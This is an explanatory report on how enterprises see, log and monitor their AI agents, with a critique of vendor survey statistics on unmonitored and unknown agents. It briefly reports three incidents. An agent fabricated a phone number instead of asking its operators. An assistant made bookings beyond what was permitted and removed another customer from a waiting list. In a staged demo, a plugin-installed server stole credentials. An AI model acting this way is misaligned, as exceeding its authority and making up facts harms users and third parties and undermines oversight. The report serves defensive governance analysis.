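# Visibility gaps in enterprise AI deployments: unlogged agents, unmonitored communication between agents, and low confidence in input data

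## What an enterprise AI agent is and what it means to see what it does

An AI agent is software in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing steps and calling tools to carry them out, without needing approval for every step. When a customer wants a refund, a chatbot can draft a reply, while an agent can look up the order, issue the refund and send the reply. Companies use agents in sales, customer support, human resources and IT. The organisation that puts an agent to work is its deployer. The deployer, the maker of the model and the seller of the product in which the model runs are often three different companies.

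Visibility is the deployer's ability to find out which agents it has and what they do. It can fail in three ways. Agents may run without leaving enough of a record to reconstruct their actions, and some run without the security team knowing they exist. Agents may pass information and instructions to one another unmonitored. They may also act on business data that the company does not trust.

### From instruction to action

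Researchers have never agreed on what counts as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent products and set four tests instead of proposing a definition. A system had to work with little human supervision, pursue a high-level objective, change things in its environment, and handle instructions that leave out many details. In practice, this meant among other things that it could reliably make at least three tool calls by itself and had write access to a computer. A system that can only read may give wrong answers, but it depends on a person to act on them.

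*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) lists the parts of an agentic AI system as a language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote this guidance with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues point out in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) that the model alone is not an agent. It needs a program around it, the orchestration layer, which breaks the goal into smaller tasks and keeps the work going from one step to the next.

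An agent works in a loop, which starts with an instruction from a person or a trigger such as an incoming email. The orchestration layer sends the model the instruction, a description of the available tools and anything useful from memory. The model replies with text, often a tool call, which is a request to another program to do something such as query a database, send an email or make a payment. The orchestration layer passes the request to the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces the next step. The loop continues until the model returns a final answer or something interrupts it. Instead of making tool calls, some agents operate a computer as a person would, reading screenshots and moving the cursor. Some also start other agents to handle parts of the job.

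So the model never touches the database or the bank. It produces text, and other software acts on the text. Evidence of a single action is therefore in at least two places, which Bollinger and colleagues call the inference layer (the calls to the model) and the execution layer (the use of the tools). Different companies may own these layers. A deployer that kept no record cannot run the task again to see what happened, because the same prompt can lead to different actions on different occasions, as the Australian Signals Directorate warns.

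A log is a stored record of events that software makes whether or not anyone reads it. A trace links the records of all the steps in one task, and each timed step is called a span. If a log shows that a payment left at 10:42, a trace would connect that payment to the instruction, model calls and database queries that came before it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that agents should in one respect be easier to follow than employees, since developers can build them to record everything they do in detail. It adds that visibility remains limited, partly because agents work too fast and at too large a scale for the usual ways of monitoring.

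### Three agents and an invoice

An invented company that makes garden furniture receives an invoice for 18,400 euros by email, and three agents deal with it. The reading agent opens the attachment, extracts the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount, and saves them in a shared table. The matching agent reads these details from the table, finds the supplier in the company's records, compares the invoice with the purchase order and sends the payment agent a message that the invoice is in order. The payment agent takes the bank account from the supplier record and orders the bank to transfer the money. Company policy requires a human signature only above 20,000 euros, so no person looks at this invoice.

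A clerk in the accounts department made the reading agent with a low-code tool, which lets people build software without programming. The matching agent came as a feature of the purchasing software the company rents. The company's own engineers built the payment agent.

### Who holds the records

Those origins largely determine who can say afterwards what an agent did. The deployer of an agent built in-house, such as the payment agent, typically rents the model from a provider and runs everything else on its own servers or in its own cloud account. The model provider logs calls to the model, and the deployer's systems log the use of tools. The deployer's engineers can also collect a full trace, including the model's inputs and outputs, if they install software to do so. The provider's logs are a weak fallback because, according to Bollinger and colleagues, some providers let enterprise customers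 switch off the logging of inputs and outputs entirely and demand the deletion of whatever remains.

When an agent comes built into business software, the vendor can see more of what it does than the client can. The vendor designed the agent, may run it for hundreds of clients at once, and holds the detailed records for all of them. Each client gets a filtered view of its own activity through the vendor's reporting pages. The client cannot see the calls to the model or whether other clients have had the same fault. The garden-furniture company could learn from its purchasing software that the matching agent approved the invoice, but quite possibly not how the agent reached that decision.

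Low-code tools split knowledge of the agent differently. On platforms such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio or Salesforce's Agentforce, the user arranges triggers and actions on a visual canvas; in HubSpot's Breeze, the user fills in a template. A person takes part in every step of the design, but once the agent is running, a new email or a changed database entry may trigger it without human involvement. Staufer and colleagues describe the finished agent as a joint product of the platform and the business user, neither of whom can fully see what the other contributed. The platform cannot foresee what the user will do with the agent, and the user cannot inspect the model's behaviour. Staufer and colleagues also found that for many enterprise agents, the public documentation does not make clear whether anyone can monitor individual runs. If the clerk who made the reading agent never told the IT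 department, the agent is also unsanctioned, and nobody responsible for security knows that there are records to ask for.

Coding agents on employees' laptops are a fourth case. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run in a terminal window with direct access to the files on the machine, while the model that directs it runs on Anthropic's servers. The evidence of what happened to the files stays on the laptop and by default does not reach the employer's central monitoring. According to SigNoz, which sells monitoring software, the master switch for exporting activity records is off by default. Administrators can configure the export for all users at once through a managed settings file, according to Anthropic's documentation, and Anthropic collects operational data through a separate channel. Exported records can also be incomplete. For Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work,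 Anthropic states that the text of users' prompts reaches the company's collector only if the company has turned on content capture.

The extreme case is an agent that runs entirely on a local machine with a downloadable model. No provider sees its calls and no vendor keeps a copy, so any record of them is on that machine.

### MCP and A2A

Agents from such different sources need common ways to connect, and two open protocols recur in any discussion of what a deployer can see.

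The Model Context Protocol (MCP) links agents to tools and data. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a single replacement for the custom connectors that each new data source used to require. The program that runs the agent, called the host, connects to servers that each supply particular tools or data. Under MCP's design principles, the full conversation stays with the host and no server can inspect another, so a server's log can cover only its own part of a task.

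Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, links agents to one another. An agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and delegate tasks to it with no human in between (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). The delegating agent receives the card, a task number and the states the task passes through. According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), it does not receive the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan.

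The same foundation has housed both protocols since August 2026, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). In the invoice example, suppose the payment agent reaches the bank through MCP and the matching agent messages the payment agent over A2A. The reading agent uses neither protocol when it writes to the shared table, but this is still inter-agent communication, which includes any passing of information or instructions from one agent to another, directly or through shared files, records or memory.

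### Five questions in one word

When a security officer complains of poor visibility, the complaint may be about any of five things:

1. Does the organisation know that the agent exists?
2. Does anything record what the agent does?
3. Can anyone attribute each action, that is, establish which agent took it and for which person?
4. Does anyone examine the record, or watch the activity as it happens?
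5. Can anyone stop or correct the agent?

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) made an earlier, coarser division. It assessed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as three ways to see more of what agents do. The paper also distinguished visibility from explainability, which is whether one can understand why a system produced a given output. The distinction matters because a company might have a perfect record of the matching agent's steps and still not know why the model accepted one invoice and rejected a similar one.

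The first question can be answered with an inventory that lists each of the organisation's agents with its owner, purpose and access rights, but an inventory doesn't show what the agents do. A company may know exactly which of its developers use Claude Code from the licences it bought, yet have no central record of what the agent has done because nobody turned on the export.

Even when actions are logged, the records may not show who was responsible for them. If all three invoice agents sign in to the finance system with the same account, the log will show the payment but not which agent ordered it. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a worse hypothetical case in which a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains the agent's privileges, then modifies contracts and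 approves payments. Every action runs under the trusted agent's identity, so the audit log accurately records which account approved the payments, but the activity looks legitimate and is discovered late.

A company can keep good records of what its agents do without anyone reading them. Monitoring means having people or software examine records or live activity to notice problems. Bollinger and colleagues describe a research trial in which an agent made up a phone number when it could have asked its operators for the right one. The agent was logged but not monitored, so the researchers found the evidence only when they analysed the logs afterwards. With the same delay, a company that pays invoices within the hour would discover an agent's mistake only after the money had gone.

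Someone who can see what an agent is doing may still be unable to stop it. Some of the browser agents that Staufer and colleagues examined give the user no practical way to intervene between the prompt and the end of the task, and on some enterprise platforms the only stop control halts every agent at once or withdraws the whole deployment. A finance manager who sees the payment agent order a wrong transfer might have to choose between letting it through and shutting down all payments. Stopping an agent may also come too late to undo what it has done. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an AI assistant that a user had asked to reserve gym classes. The assistant made bookings beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not approved and the assistant could not reverse.

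Oversight means monitoring an agent and giving a named person the authority and ability to stop or correct it. Official guidance tends to list these components separately, although the word is often used to mean monitoring alone. A July 2026 notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists live monitoring, alerts, logging and a means of halting the agent as distinct mechanisms, and the standard of Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has separate entries for real-time monitoring, human review, human intervention and escalation. A deployer can buy monitoring software but still has to name the person who can stop or correct the agent.

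The answers to the earlier of the five questions mostly limit the answers to the later ones. Nobody can review logs that do not exist, and an officer who cannot tell which of three agents misbehaved will have trouble stopping the right one. But a company can sometimes stop an agent it does not know about. The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance recommends refusing access to any agent or cryptographic key that is missing from a trusted registry. This rule would lock out the clerk's reading agent even if nobody knew it existed.

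All five questions also apply to exchanges between agents, where they are harder to answer. The garden-furniture company might keep a complete log for each of its three agents and still have no record linking the row in the shared table to the message that followed it. The joint guidance describes a similar scenario, in which several agents approve a payment together and the result is wrong. Each agent had a narrow remit and the logs are fragmented, so it is hard to tell which component caused the error.

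Low confidence in input data is a different gap, because a company could answer yes to all five questions and still have it. Suppose the supplier changed banks in the spring and nobody updated the record. The reading agent extracts the right amount, the matching agent finds the right supplier, and the payment agent sends 18,400 euros to the old account. The trace would be complete, with every span in order and every action attributed to the right agent. To find the fault, someone would have to check the supplier record itself, which was wrong before the agents started work. Digital NSW (2025), the digital agency of the New South Wales government, warns that one agent's mistake can spread when other agents copy it or accept it without question. An outdated database entry can spread in the same way.

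## The claim that half of enterprise agents run unmonitored

The most quoted figure on unmonitored agents comes from Gravitee (2026), a company that sells software for managing them, though its main product manages APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another). In February 2026 it announced that large firms in the United States and Britain had deployed 3 million AI agents. It described 47% of them, an estimated 1.5 million, as "not actively monitored and not secured" and "at risk of going rogue". Trade papers, vendors and bloggers have since repeated both numbers, but some report 47% as the share that is monitored.

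### The poll behind the figure

The announcement promoted a report called *State of AI Agent Security 2026*, which is based on an opinion poll. Gravitee describes the method most fully at the end of a later press release, *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026). The polling company Opinion Matters questioned 750 people in December 2025, 500 in the United States and 250 in Britain. They were chief information and technology officers, vice-presidents of engineering, and heads of platform or API management, at banks and other firms with at least 250 employees. Gravitee does not say in the release how Opinion Matters found these people, what it told them to count as an agent, or how it worded the question about monitoring.

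Some accounts put the sample at 919. OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can’t stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* reproduces a passage from the news site VentureBeat with that number, and nocode.tech's *88% of Companies Have Already Seen AI Agent Security Failures* (2026) describes the sample as 919 organisations. A writer may have confused Gravitee's poll with *The Pulse of Agentic AI 2026* (2026), a survey of exactly 919 senior leaders that the monitoring vendor Dynatrace published two weeks before Gravitee's announcement. Or Gravitee's report may combine the poll with answers from another 169 people, though its methodology note mentions none. Either way, the headline percentage belongs with the 750, since Gravitee gave that sample when it announced the result. The security vendor NeuralTrust has published a different report with the same title as Gravitee's, *The State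 of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026).

### 47% monitored or 47% unmonitored

The day after the announcement, CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) gave the average share of agents "not actively monitored and secured" as 53%, whereas Gravitee had said 47%. Two other articles give figures consistent with 53%. Quinn's *1.5 Million Enterprise AI Agents At Risk of ‘Going Rogue’* reports that organisations monitor or secure an average of 47% of their agents. Dumbris's *85.6% of Your Deployed Agents Don't Have Full IT Approval* (2026), a blog post for a product that vets agents' connections to tools, puts the unmonitored share at 52.9%.

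| Account | Covered | Not covered | How the account describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitee, February release | 53% (implied) | 47% | "not actively monitored and not secured" |
| CSO Online | 47% (implied) | 53% | "not actively monitored and secured" |
| Quinn | 47% | more than half | monitored or secured |
| Dumbris | 47.1% (implied) | 52.9% | unmonitored or only partially monitored |
| nocode.tech | 52% | nearly half | monitoring coverage |

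Most likely, the report gives 47.1% as the share of agents that firms do monitor or secure, and the press release mistakenly presents it as the share they don't. The only account in the table that matches the release is nocode.tech's, which also misdates the February report to the summer. If this was a mistake, it worked against the company's commercial interest, because the correct figure is more alarming.

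Gravitee's press office kept to its reading in March, when it published "unmonitored" shares for five industries, from 42.41% in healthcare to 50.10% in manufacturing, and singled out manufacturing and telecommunications as blind spots. The five figures average 46.9%, so they very probably come from the same column of data as the 47%. If that column holds the monitored share, the ranking is also backwards, and manufacturing would be the best monitored of the five industries and healthcare the worst.

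The last column of the table matters as much as the percentages. Monitoring an agent is different from securing it, and a question that asks about both at once is what pollsters call double-barrelled. Suppose a firm has 100 agents. It monitors and secures 30 of them, only monitors 20, only secures 10, and does neither for 40. Its technology chief should answer 60% if asked what share the firm monitors *or* secures, and 30% if asked what share it monitors *and* secures. Neither answer gives the share it monitors, which is 50%.

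The meaning of the 52.9% figure therefore depends on which word Opinion Matters used. If it was "or", as Quinn writes, some of the covered agents may have restricted access rights but no monitoring, so the unmonitored share would be at least 52.9%. If it was "and", as CSO Online writes, some of the uncovered agents may be monitored but poorly secured, so the unmonitored share would be at most 52.9%. "Secured" could also mean anything from a password to a sealed-off test environment.

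### From 36.9 agents to three million

Nobody counted three million agents. According to CSO Online, respondents' firms had a mean of 36.9 agents each, and the total comes from applying that mean to government estimates of 77,000 American and 8,250 British businesses with 250 or more employees. The multiplication is easy to repeat:

36.9 × 85,250 ≈ 3.15 million agents

Of these, 47% is 1.48 million and 53% is 1.67 million. The well-known figure of 1.5 million therefore depends on 47% being the unmonitored share, which probably swaps the monitored and unmonitored shares. CSO Online printed 1.5 million in its headline and 53% in its text, which are inconsistent.

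The mean of 36.9 may not reflect a typical firm, because a few firms with very many agents can raise it a lot. For example, if 745 of the 750 firms had 20 agents each and the other five had about 2,550 each, the mean would still be about 36.9. A median, the value for the firm in the middle, would be less affected, but the published accounts give only the mean. It is also unclear whether the mean includes firms with no agents. Quinn reports that 81% of development teams were past the planning stage. If about 81% of large firms use agents, and 36.9 is the average among those firms only, the total drops to roughly 2.5 million. The software vendor Jitterbit (2026) surveyed more than 1,500 IT decision-makers on three continents and found an average of 28 agents among organisations that had deployed any. Using 28 for every firm would give 2.4 million.

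Respondents may also have counted different things. In its press releases, Gravitee defines AI agents as "digital workers" that carry out complex tasks without human interference. A respondent who applied that definition strictly would leave out an assistant that waits for approval at each step, while a looser respondent might include every chatbot the company uses. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* needed four tests to decide which products qualified, and a technology chief filling in a questionnaire is unlikely to have put the company's software through similar tests.

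A subtler problem concerns the percentage. The 47.1% is an average of firms' percentages, and this is not the same as a percentage of agents. Take two firms:

- Firm A has 10 agents and monitors 90% of them, which is 9 agents.
- Firm B has 190 agents and monitors 10% of them, which is 19 agents.

The average of 90% and 10% is 50%, but the two firms together monitor only 28 of their 200 agents, or 14%. If firm A monitored 10% of its agents and firm B monitored 90%, the average would still be 50%, but the firms would together monitor 86% of their agents.

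To get from the survey to a number of unmonitored agents, one needs to know whether firms with many agents monitor a larger or a smaller part of them. In symbols, if *n* is a firm's number of agents and *u* the share it does not monitor, then

mean(*n* × *u*) = mean(*n*) × mean(*u*) + cov(*n*, *u*)

where the last term, the covariance, is positive if big fleets tend to be the badly monitored ones. In the example as first given, the two means multiply to 50 unmonitored agents per firm. The true figure is 86, and the covariance supplies the missing 36. Gravitee's 1.5 million leaves this term out, which amounts to assuming that it is zero. It could plausibly go either way. A firm with hundreds of agents is more likely to employ a team to run them centrally, but it may have hundreds precisely because it let every department build its own.

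### The 14.4% with full security approval

Readers have also mistaken a percentage of firms for a percentage of agents in another result of the same survey. According to Dumbris, 14.4% of organisations had full security and IT approval for all their agents. The other 85.6% had at least some agents in production without it. A company that approved 99 of its 100 agents is in the 85.6%, as is a company that approved none.

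Dumbris explains this clearly, but only after presenting 85.6% in the headline and several opening paragraphs as the proportion of *agents* lacking approval. The distinction may not matter to an auditor, since one unapproved agent is enough for an adverse finding, and Dumbris argues that the organisation is the right unit for this reason. However, the survey does not measure how common unapproved agents are.

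Approval also differs from monitoring. It means somebody looked at an agent before it went live. The security team might approve the garden-furniture company's payment agent in January and never look at it again, or it might closely monitor a reading agent it never formally approved.

### The June 2026 count

Opinion Matters conducted a second poll of 750 executives for Gravitee, which published the first results on 2 June 2026. By then, according to Gravitee's *New data shows 7 million AI agents already at large* (2026), the number of agents had more than doubled. Later that month, *Millions of AI agents are running unsupervised, survey warns* (Mitchell, 2026) put the total at 7,239,650 agents, of which 2,445,553 were fully autonomous.

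Mitchell writes that respondents reported these agents, but that can't be literally true, because it would mean an average of almost 9,700 agents at each of the 750 firms. Dividing the totals by the 85,250 firms in the earlier estimate gives a much more believable 84.9 agents per firm, 28.7 of them fully autonomous. Averages of 85.0 agents per American firm and 84.2 per British firm would give exactly the larger total, though so would other pairs of averages. The smaller total is 33.78% of the larger one. Both look like extrapolations of the same kind as in December, printed without rounding.

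On an unchanged base, the average large firm went from 36.9 agents to 84.9 in about six months. Gravitee concludes that the agent population is doubling every six months. Firms certainly adopted agents quickly in 2026, but two polls are weak evidence for a growth rate, particularly when a few very large fleets in the second sample could account for much of the difference. A broader definition of an agent would also raise the count. For example, respondents in June might have included agents added to their office software over the spring, even if their firms had deployed nothing themselves.

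The June survey also used a different measure of control. Mitchell's "unsupervised" agents are the fully autonomous ones, which Gravitee defines as systems that can decide and act without approval. By that definition, the payment agent in the invoice example is fully autonomous for any sum below 20,000 euros, even if a finance officer watches every transfer and can stop it. An agent that asks permission for each step, however, may leave no record that anyone reviews. A fall from 53% "unmonitored" in December to 34% "unsupervised" in June would not show progress, because the two numbers measure different things. The June figures also fit poorly with Gravitee's description of agents as working without human interference, since by its count two thirds of them need approval.

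The June publicity contains no new figure for monitoring. The nocode.tech article mentions an April follow-up by Gravitee, in which executives' confidence in their visibility had risen nine percentage points over four months while actual coverage had barely changed. This would be interesting if it held up, but the article is an opinion piece that recommends particular software platforms, and it doesn't describe the sample or give the survey question.

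### Unmonitored does not mean unlogged

After giving the 47% figure, Quinn remarked that more than half of agents were operating with "no security oversight or logging at all". The nocode.tech article describes these agents as having "No logs. No audit trail." *52% of your enterprise AI agents are running without a security log*, a post by t49qnsx7qt-kpanks on the programmers' site DEV Community, makes the claim in its title.

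None of this follows from the survey result. As far as anyone has described the survey, it did not ask about logs. An agent can have a log that nobody reads, as did the one that made up a phone number in the research trial described earlier. To be unlogged, an agent would have to leave no record at the model provider, in the databases and payment systems it used, or on the machine where it ran. Some agents may come close, such as one that runs a downloaded model on an employee's laptop.

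When a company loses money, it can still work out which agent paid whom from logs that nobody was reading, though it will discover the problem late. Without any logs, it may never find out. Even the DEV Community post, whose author was offering a $997 audit, concedes that "a big chunk" of the 52.9% have some monitoring and lack only a way for humans to override them, which contradicts its title.

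It would be equally wrong to assume that the unmonitored half is well documented. According to Dumbris, 45.6% of organisations in the Gravitee survey said their agents share API keys, the secret codes programs use to identify themselves. A shared key hides which agent acted, just as a shared account would in the invoice example.

### Who paid for the number

Gravitee had a product to sell at each stage. Its February announcement ended with a description of its agent management platform. On 9 April it launched what it calls an AI Gateway, citing the finding that nearly half of agents lacked active monitoring or security as a reason. The June survey appeared in the same press release as another new platform, Gamma. The company had also taken a position before it did the research. Its *Global Business Leaders Sound Alarm on ‘Agent Governance’* (2025), published the previous August, already warned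 of "agent sprawl". Its chief executive, Rory Blundell, told CSO Online that the research began from the working hypothesis that businesses had not caught up with agent governance, and that "The research validates that."

Most surveys in this field have similar sponsors. A sponsor can usually shape the findings without falsifying anything, because it can choose which questions to ask, which answers to publish and what the headline says, and readers never see the results it left out. Having an outside body run the survey only partly solves this. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, conducted the survey in *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), but the security vendor Zenity commissioned it and helped write the questionnaire. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), an academic review of the field, warns that vendors' figures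 on monitoring gaps may reflect selection bias or commercial interest, and treats them as indicative only.

A vendor's commercial interest can also favour reassuring figures. Dynatrace surveyed large enterprises in November and December 2025, almost the same weeks as Gravitee, and reported that humans still verify 69% of decisions made by agents. It also found that 57% of organisations use observability software, which collects and displays what a system is doing, once their agents are in operation. Dynatrace sells such software, so a high adoption rate is good publicity for it. The two surveys do not strictly contradict each other, because a company that observes one agent out of fifty counts towards Dynatrace's 57% and would have told Gravitee that it monitors 2%. Still, the two press releases give very different impressions of how closely companies watch their agents.

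### Why the true share could be higher

Security people who commented at the time did not think Gravitee had exaggerated. David Shipley, who heads the security training firm Beauceron Security, told CSO Online that the only thing that shocked him was "that people think it's only 53% of agents that aren't monitored". Manish Jain, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, said that most enterprise agents run without oversight and that many organisations do not know how many they have. Neither offered a count, but their judgement carries some weight because both deal regularly with such companies and neither was selling Gravitee's product.

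Other surveys have found similar gaps. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Salt Security's State of AI and API security report* (2026) describes the gap between the deployment of agents and the security programmes meant to protect them as a recurring finding in most of the research the firm sees. Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* (2026) reports that in a Salt Security survey published in October, only 12.5% of respondents said they fully track what their agents do, which is a stricter standard. Salt Security is also a vendor, so this is agreement among interested parties. But a technology chief gains nothing by telling a pollster that half the company's agents run unmonitored, and if executives shade their answers at all, they probably understate the problem to look competent.

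The best reason to suspect an undercount is that respondents could only answer for the agents they knew about. Fewer than half of the more than 300 security chiefs and executives in Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) could confidently say where their agents were, and Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 82% of organisations had unknown agents in their environments. Security teams almost certainly do not monitor agents they have never heard of. If a firm knows of 100 agents and monitors 47, its technology chief will truthfully answer 47%. If the firm then discovers another 30 unregistered, unmonitored agents, the share falls to 36%, and its estimate of its total number of agents was also too low.

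## Agents the organisation does not know it has

An unknown agent is one that the security and IT teams have not identified, even if the employees who use it know it well. An unsanctioned agent is one those teams have not approved. An agent can be unsanctioned but known, as when a security team finds that forty developers use an unapproved coding agent and lets them continue while it reviews the product. Conversely, if a vendor adds an agent to purchasing software that a company approved years ago, the contract may well permit the agent even though nobody in security has noticed it.

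An abandoned agent has finished its work but still holds valid credentials, and anyone who steals them gets the same access. The security team may have approved the agent and then lost track of it when the project closed. In *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, a blog post for the identity-security vendor Token Security, Simko (2026) describes an agent that was low-risk in January and may still have access to a production database in December, after its creator has left.

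### How agents arrive unnoticed

An employee signs up for an AI assistant, and a consent screen asks for permission to read email and edit the calendar. Clicking "Allow" creates an OAuth grant, and the email service gives the assistant a token that lets it access the employee's data without the password. The company has not bought or installed anything. Reco's *The State of Agent Security 2026* (2026) reports that OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands and manage files, reached corporate Slack channels, calendars and drives through this kind of ordinary consent.

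Low-code builders produce agents in larger numbers. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten governance practitioners and experts at companies expanding their use of agents. They report that some companies had ended up with thousands. These agents usually run with their creator's access rights. An interviewee in healthcare explained that if someone cleared to see patient records builds an agent and shares it with an uncleared colleague, the colleague can then access the records too. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software.

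A developer can install a coding agent on a laptop in minutes, and the agent can then install more software. *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) describes a staged demonstration by the security company CrowdStrike in which Claude Code installed a plugin from a public repository. The plugin set up an MCP server on the machine, and the server tried to steal credentials at every tool call. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) calls the scripts, packages and servers that agents leave behind "second-order" shadow IT, because no employee chose them individually.

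A company can acquire an AI agent without any employee doing anything. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists a feature toggle in subscription software among the ways agents get in. If the vendor switches the feature on in an update, there is no purchase, installation or new login that might attract attention.

### Three surveys of what companies know

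The Cloud Security Alliance has published three online surveys relevant to how complete companies' lists of agents are. It conducted the surveys and analysed the answers itself, but a security vendor paid for each one and helped write the questions.

The Cloud Security Alliance reported on a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals, sponsored by Token Security. Of the respondents, 68% expressed high confidence in their visibility into agents, yet 82% had discovered at least one previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% had done so several times. They most often found these agents in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and language-model platforms (47%), followed by developer-built workflows and subscription software with built-in automation (40% each).

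At least half of the respondents must have given both answers, since 68% and 82% add up to 150%. The Alliance attributes this to misplaced confidence. However, teams usually find unknown agents by looking for them, so a company that never looks will truthfully report finding none. The press release's headline also says that 82% of enterprises *have* unknown agents, but respondents said they had *found* some, and an agent is no longer unknown once it is found. According to Simko's fuller account, the question covered any "autonomous workflow" as well as agents. The result does show that most of these companies had an incomplete list of their agents and workflows at some point during the year.

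Respondents may also have understood "visibility" in a weak sense. The Cloud Security Alliance distinguishes operational visibility, a reasonable sense of what is running, from assurance, which requires confidence that every agent is identified. A manager who has just found an unknown agent can still honestly claim operational visibility. In Token Security's *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026), the company's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, says that security leaders tend to say yes when he asks whether they have visibility, then change their answer as the conversation goes deeper. They may know their organisation's official deployments but miss coding agents on laptops or automations that employees made for themselves.

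The answers about abandoned agents are probably more reliable, because a respondent can know whether a retirement procedure exists. Only 21% had a formal one. Companies put more work into introducing agents than into retiring them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports that 59% clearly documented their agents' purpose and 68% reviewed permissions, but just 19% were highly confident that they fully retired agents.

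For the second survey, sponsored by the identity-software vendor Strata, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) questioned 285 IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. It found that 21% kept a real-time registry of their agents. That figure overstates the problem. *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports that another 32% had records that they did not update in real time, 32% planned a registry within a year, 8% had none and 9% were unsure. So about half had some list. *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) adds that only 40% of the organisations had agents in production, and a company still planning its first agent has nothing to register. If every real-time registry belonged to a company with agents in production, about half of those companies would have one.

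Zenity sponsored the third survey, which had 445 respondents in September and November 2025. More than half (54%) reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents, a range too broad to distinguish a company with one from a company with a hundred. Respondents presumably counted or guessed at agents they were aware of, so this is mainly evidence about unsanctioned agents and weak evidence about unknown ones. Only 15% told the Cloud Security Alliance that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner, and 34% put the share between 26% and 50%. An agent without an owner is likely to be abandoned because nobody is responsible for switching it off.

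### The many meanings of 21%

Two of these surveys reported 21%, one for registries and one for retirement, and at least five other 21% figures are in circulation. Akto's *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report* (2025) gives 21% as the share of companies with a fully maintained inventory, which the headline of the vendor's press release shortened to "Visibility". Akto also reports that 79% lack a governance policy for agents' permissions and monitoring. Because the two figures add up to 100%, they may come from the same survey answer.

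Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* (2026) cites a 21% figure from a briefing by the AIUC-1 Consortium, a group that promotes a security standard for agents, but doesn't name the survey behind it. Other 21% figures measure different things. Accounting Today's *Many expect to use AI agents* reports one from the consulting firm Deloitte on mature governance, and Deloitte's *The State of AI in the Enterprise* describes the sample. The figure in Kiteworks' *AI Agent Governance Gap Confirmed by Three 2026 Surveys* concerns the power to cut an agent off. Okta's survey figure measures a poor practice rather than a good one.

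| Source | What 21% reported | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Strata | a real-time registry of agents | 285 IT and security professionals, autumn 2025 |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | a formal process for retiring agents | 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 |
| Akto | a fully maintained inventory of agents and MCP connections | more than 100 security leaders and architects, 2025 |
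| Help Net Security, on AIUC-1 | complete visibility into agents' permissions, tool use or data access | executives, survey unnamed |
| Deloitte | a mature model for governing autonomous agents | 3,235 senior leaders, August–September 2025 |
| Kiteworks | the ability to end a misbehaving agent's access automatically | 459 organisations |
| Okta | shared credentials or broad service accounts for agents | 306 security executives, June 2026 |

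The agreement is a coincidence, because the figures measure different things. Answers to more closely related questions vary widely. In the Okta survey, 47% of security chiefs were confident that they could identify all their agents, and fewer than 30% agreed strongly. Yet 86% of the 650 or more security leaders in the Purple Book Community's *State of AI Risk Management 2026 report* (2026) claimed a complete inventory of their AI, while 59% admitted to having ungoverned shadow AI. eSecurity Planet's *The State of AI Risk Management in 2026* offers the likely explanation that many such inventories list only approved tools and uses. An inventory of that kind can list everything it is meant to cover and still omit every unknown agent.

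### Measured activity

In August 2026 Reco, which sells software for finding and controlling AI tools, published an analysis of anonymised telemetry from 62 large enterprises in finance, healthcare, retail and telecommunications. Telemetry is the activity data that installed software sends back to its maker, so it does not depend on anyone's confidence. *Four in five AI tools lack IT oversight, Reco finds* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that IT or security teams had approved only 20% of the AI tools in use. Reco also counted 414 unsanctioned AI tools per 1,000 employees at small and mid-size firms. Companies had authorised 79% of their rented software applications as a whole, but Reco mentions that figure in connection with the smaller firms, so it may not describe the same companies as the 20%.

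These are counts of AI tools, which include browser extensions and MCP servers according to SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight*, so many of them are not agents. If Reco counted each product once, an approved assistant with 10,000 users counts the same as an extension that one person tried. In its publicity, Reco also describes unapproved tools as having "no IT oversight", although these teams had Reco software that could show them the tools.

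Reco's data from 62 enterprises show that the problem exists in real companies, and are better evidence of this than an opinion poll. Because the enterprises are all Reco customers, the data cannot give a rate for companies in general. Firms may buy discovery software because they already suspect a problem, which would make Reco's figures too high, or because they are unusually careful, which would make the figures too low. The data also include only what Reco's platform can recognise, which is more than 260 AI agents and applications but not scripts that employees write themselves.

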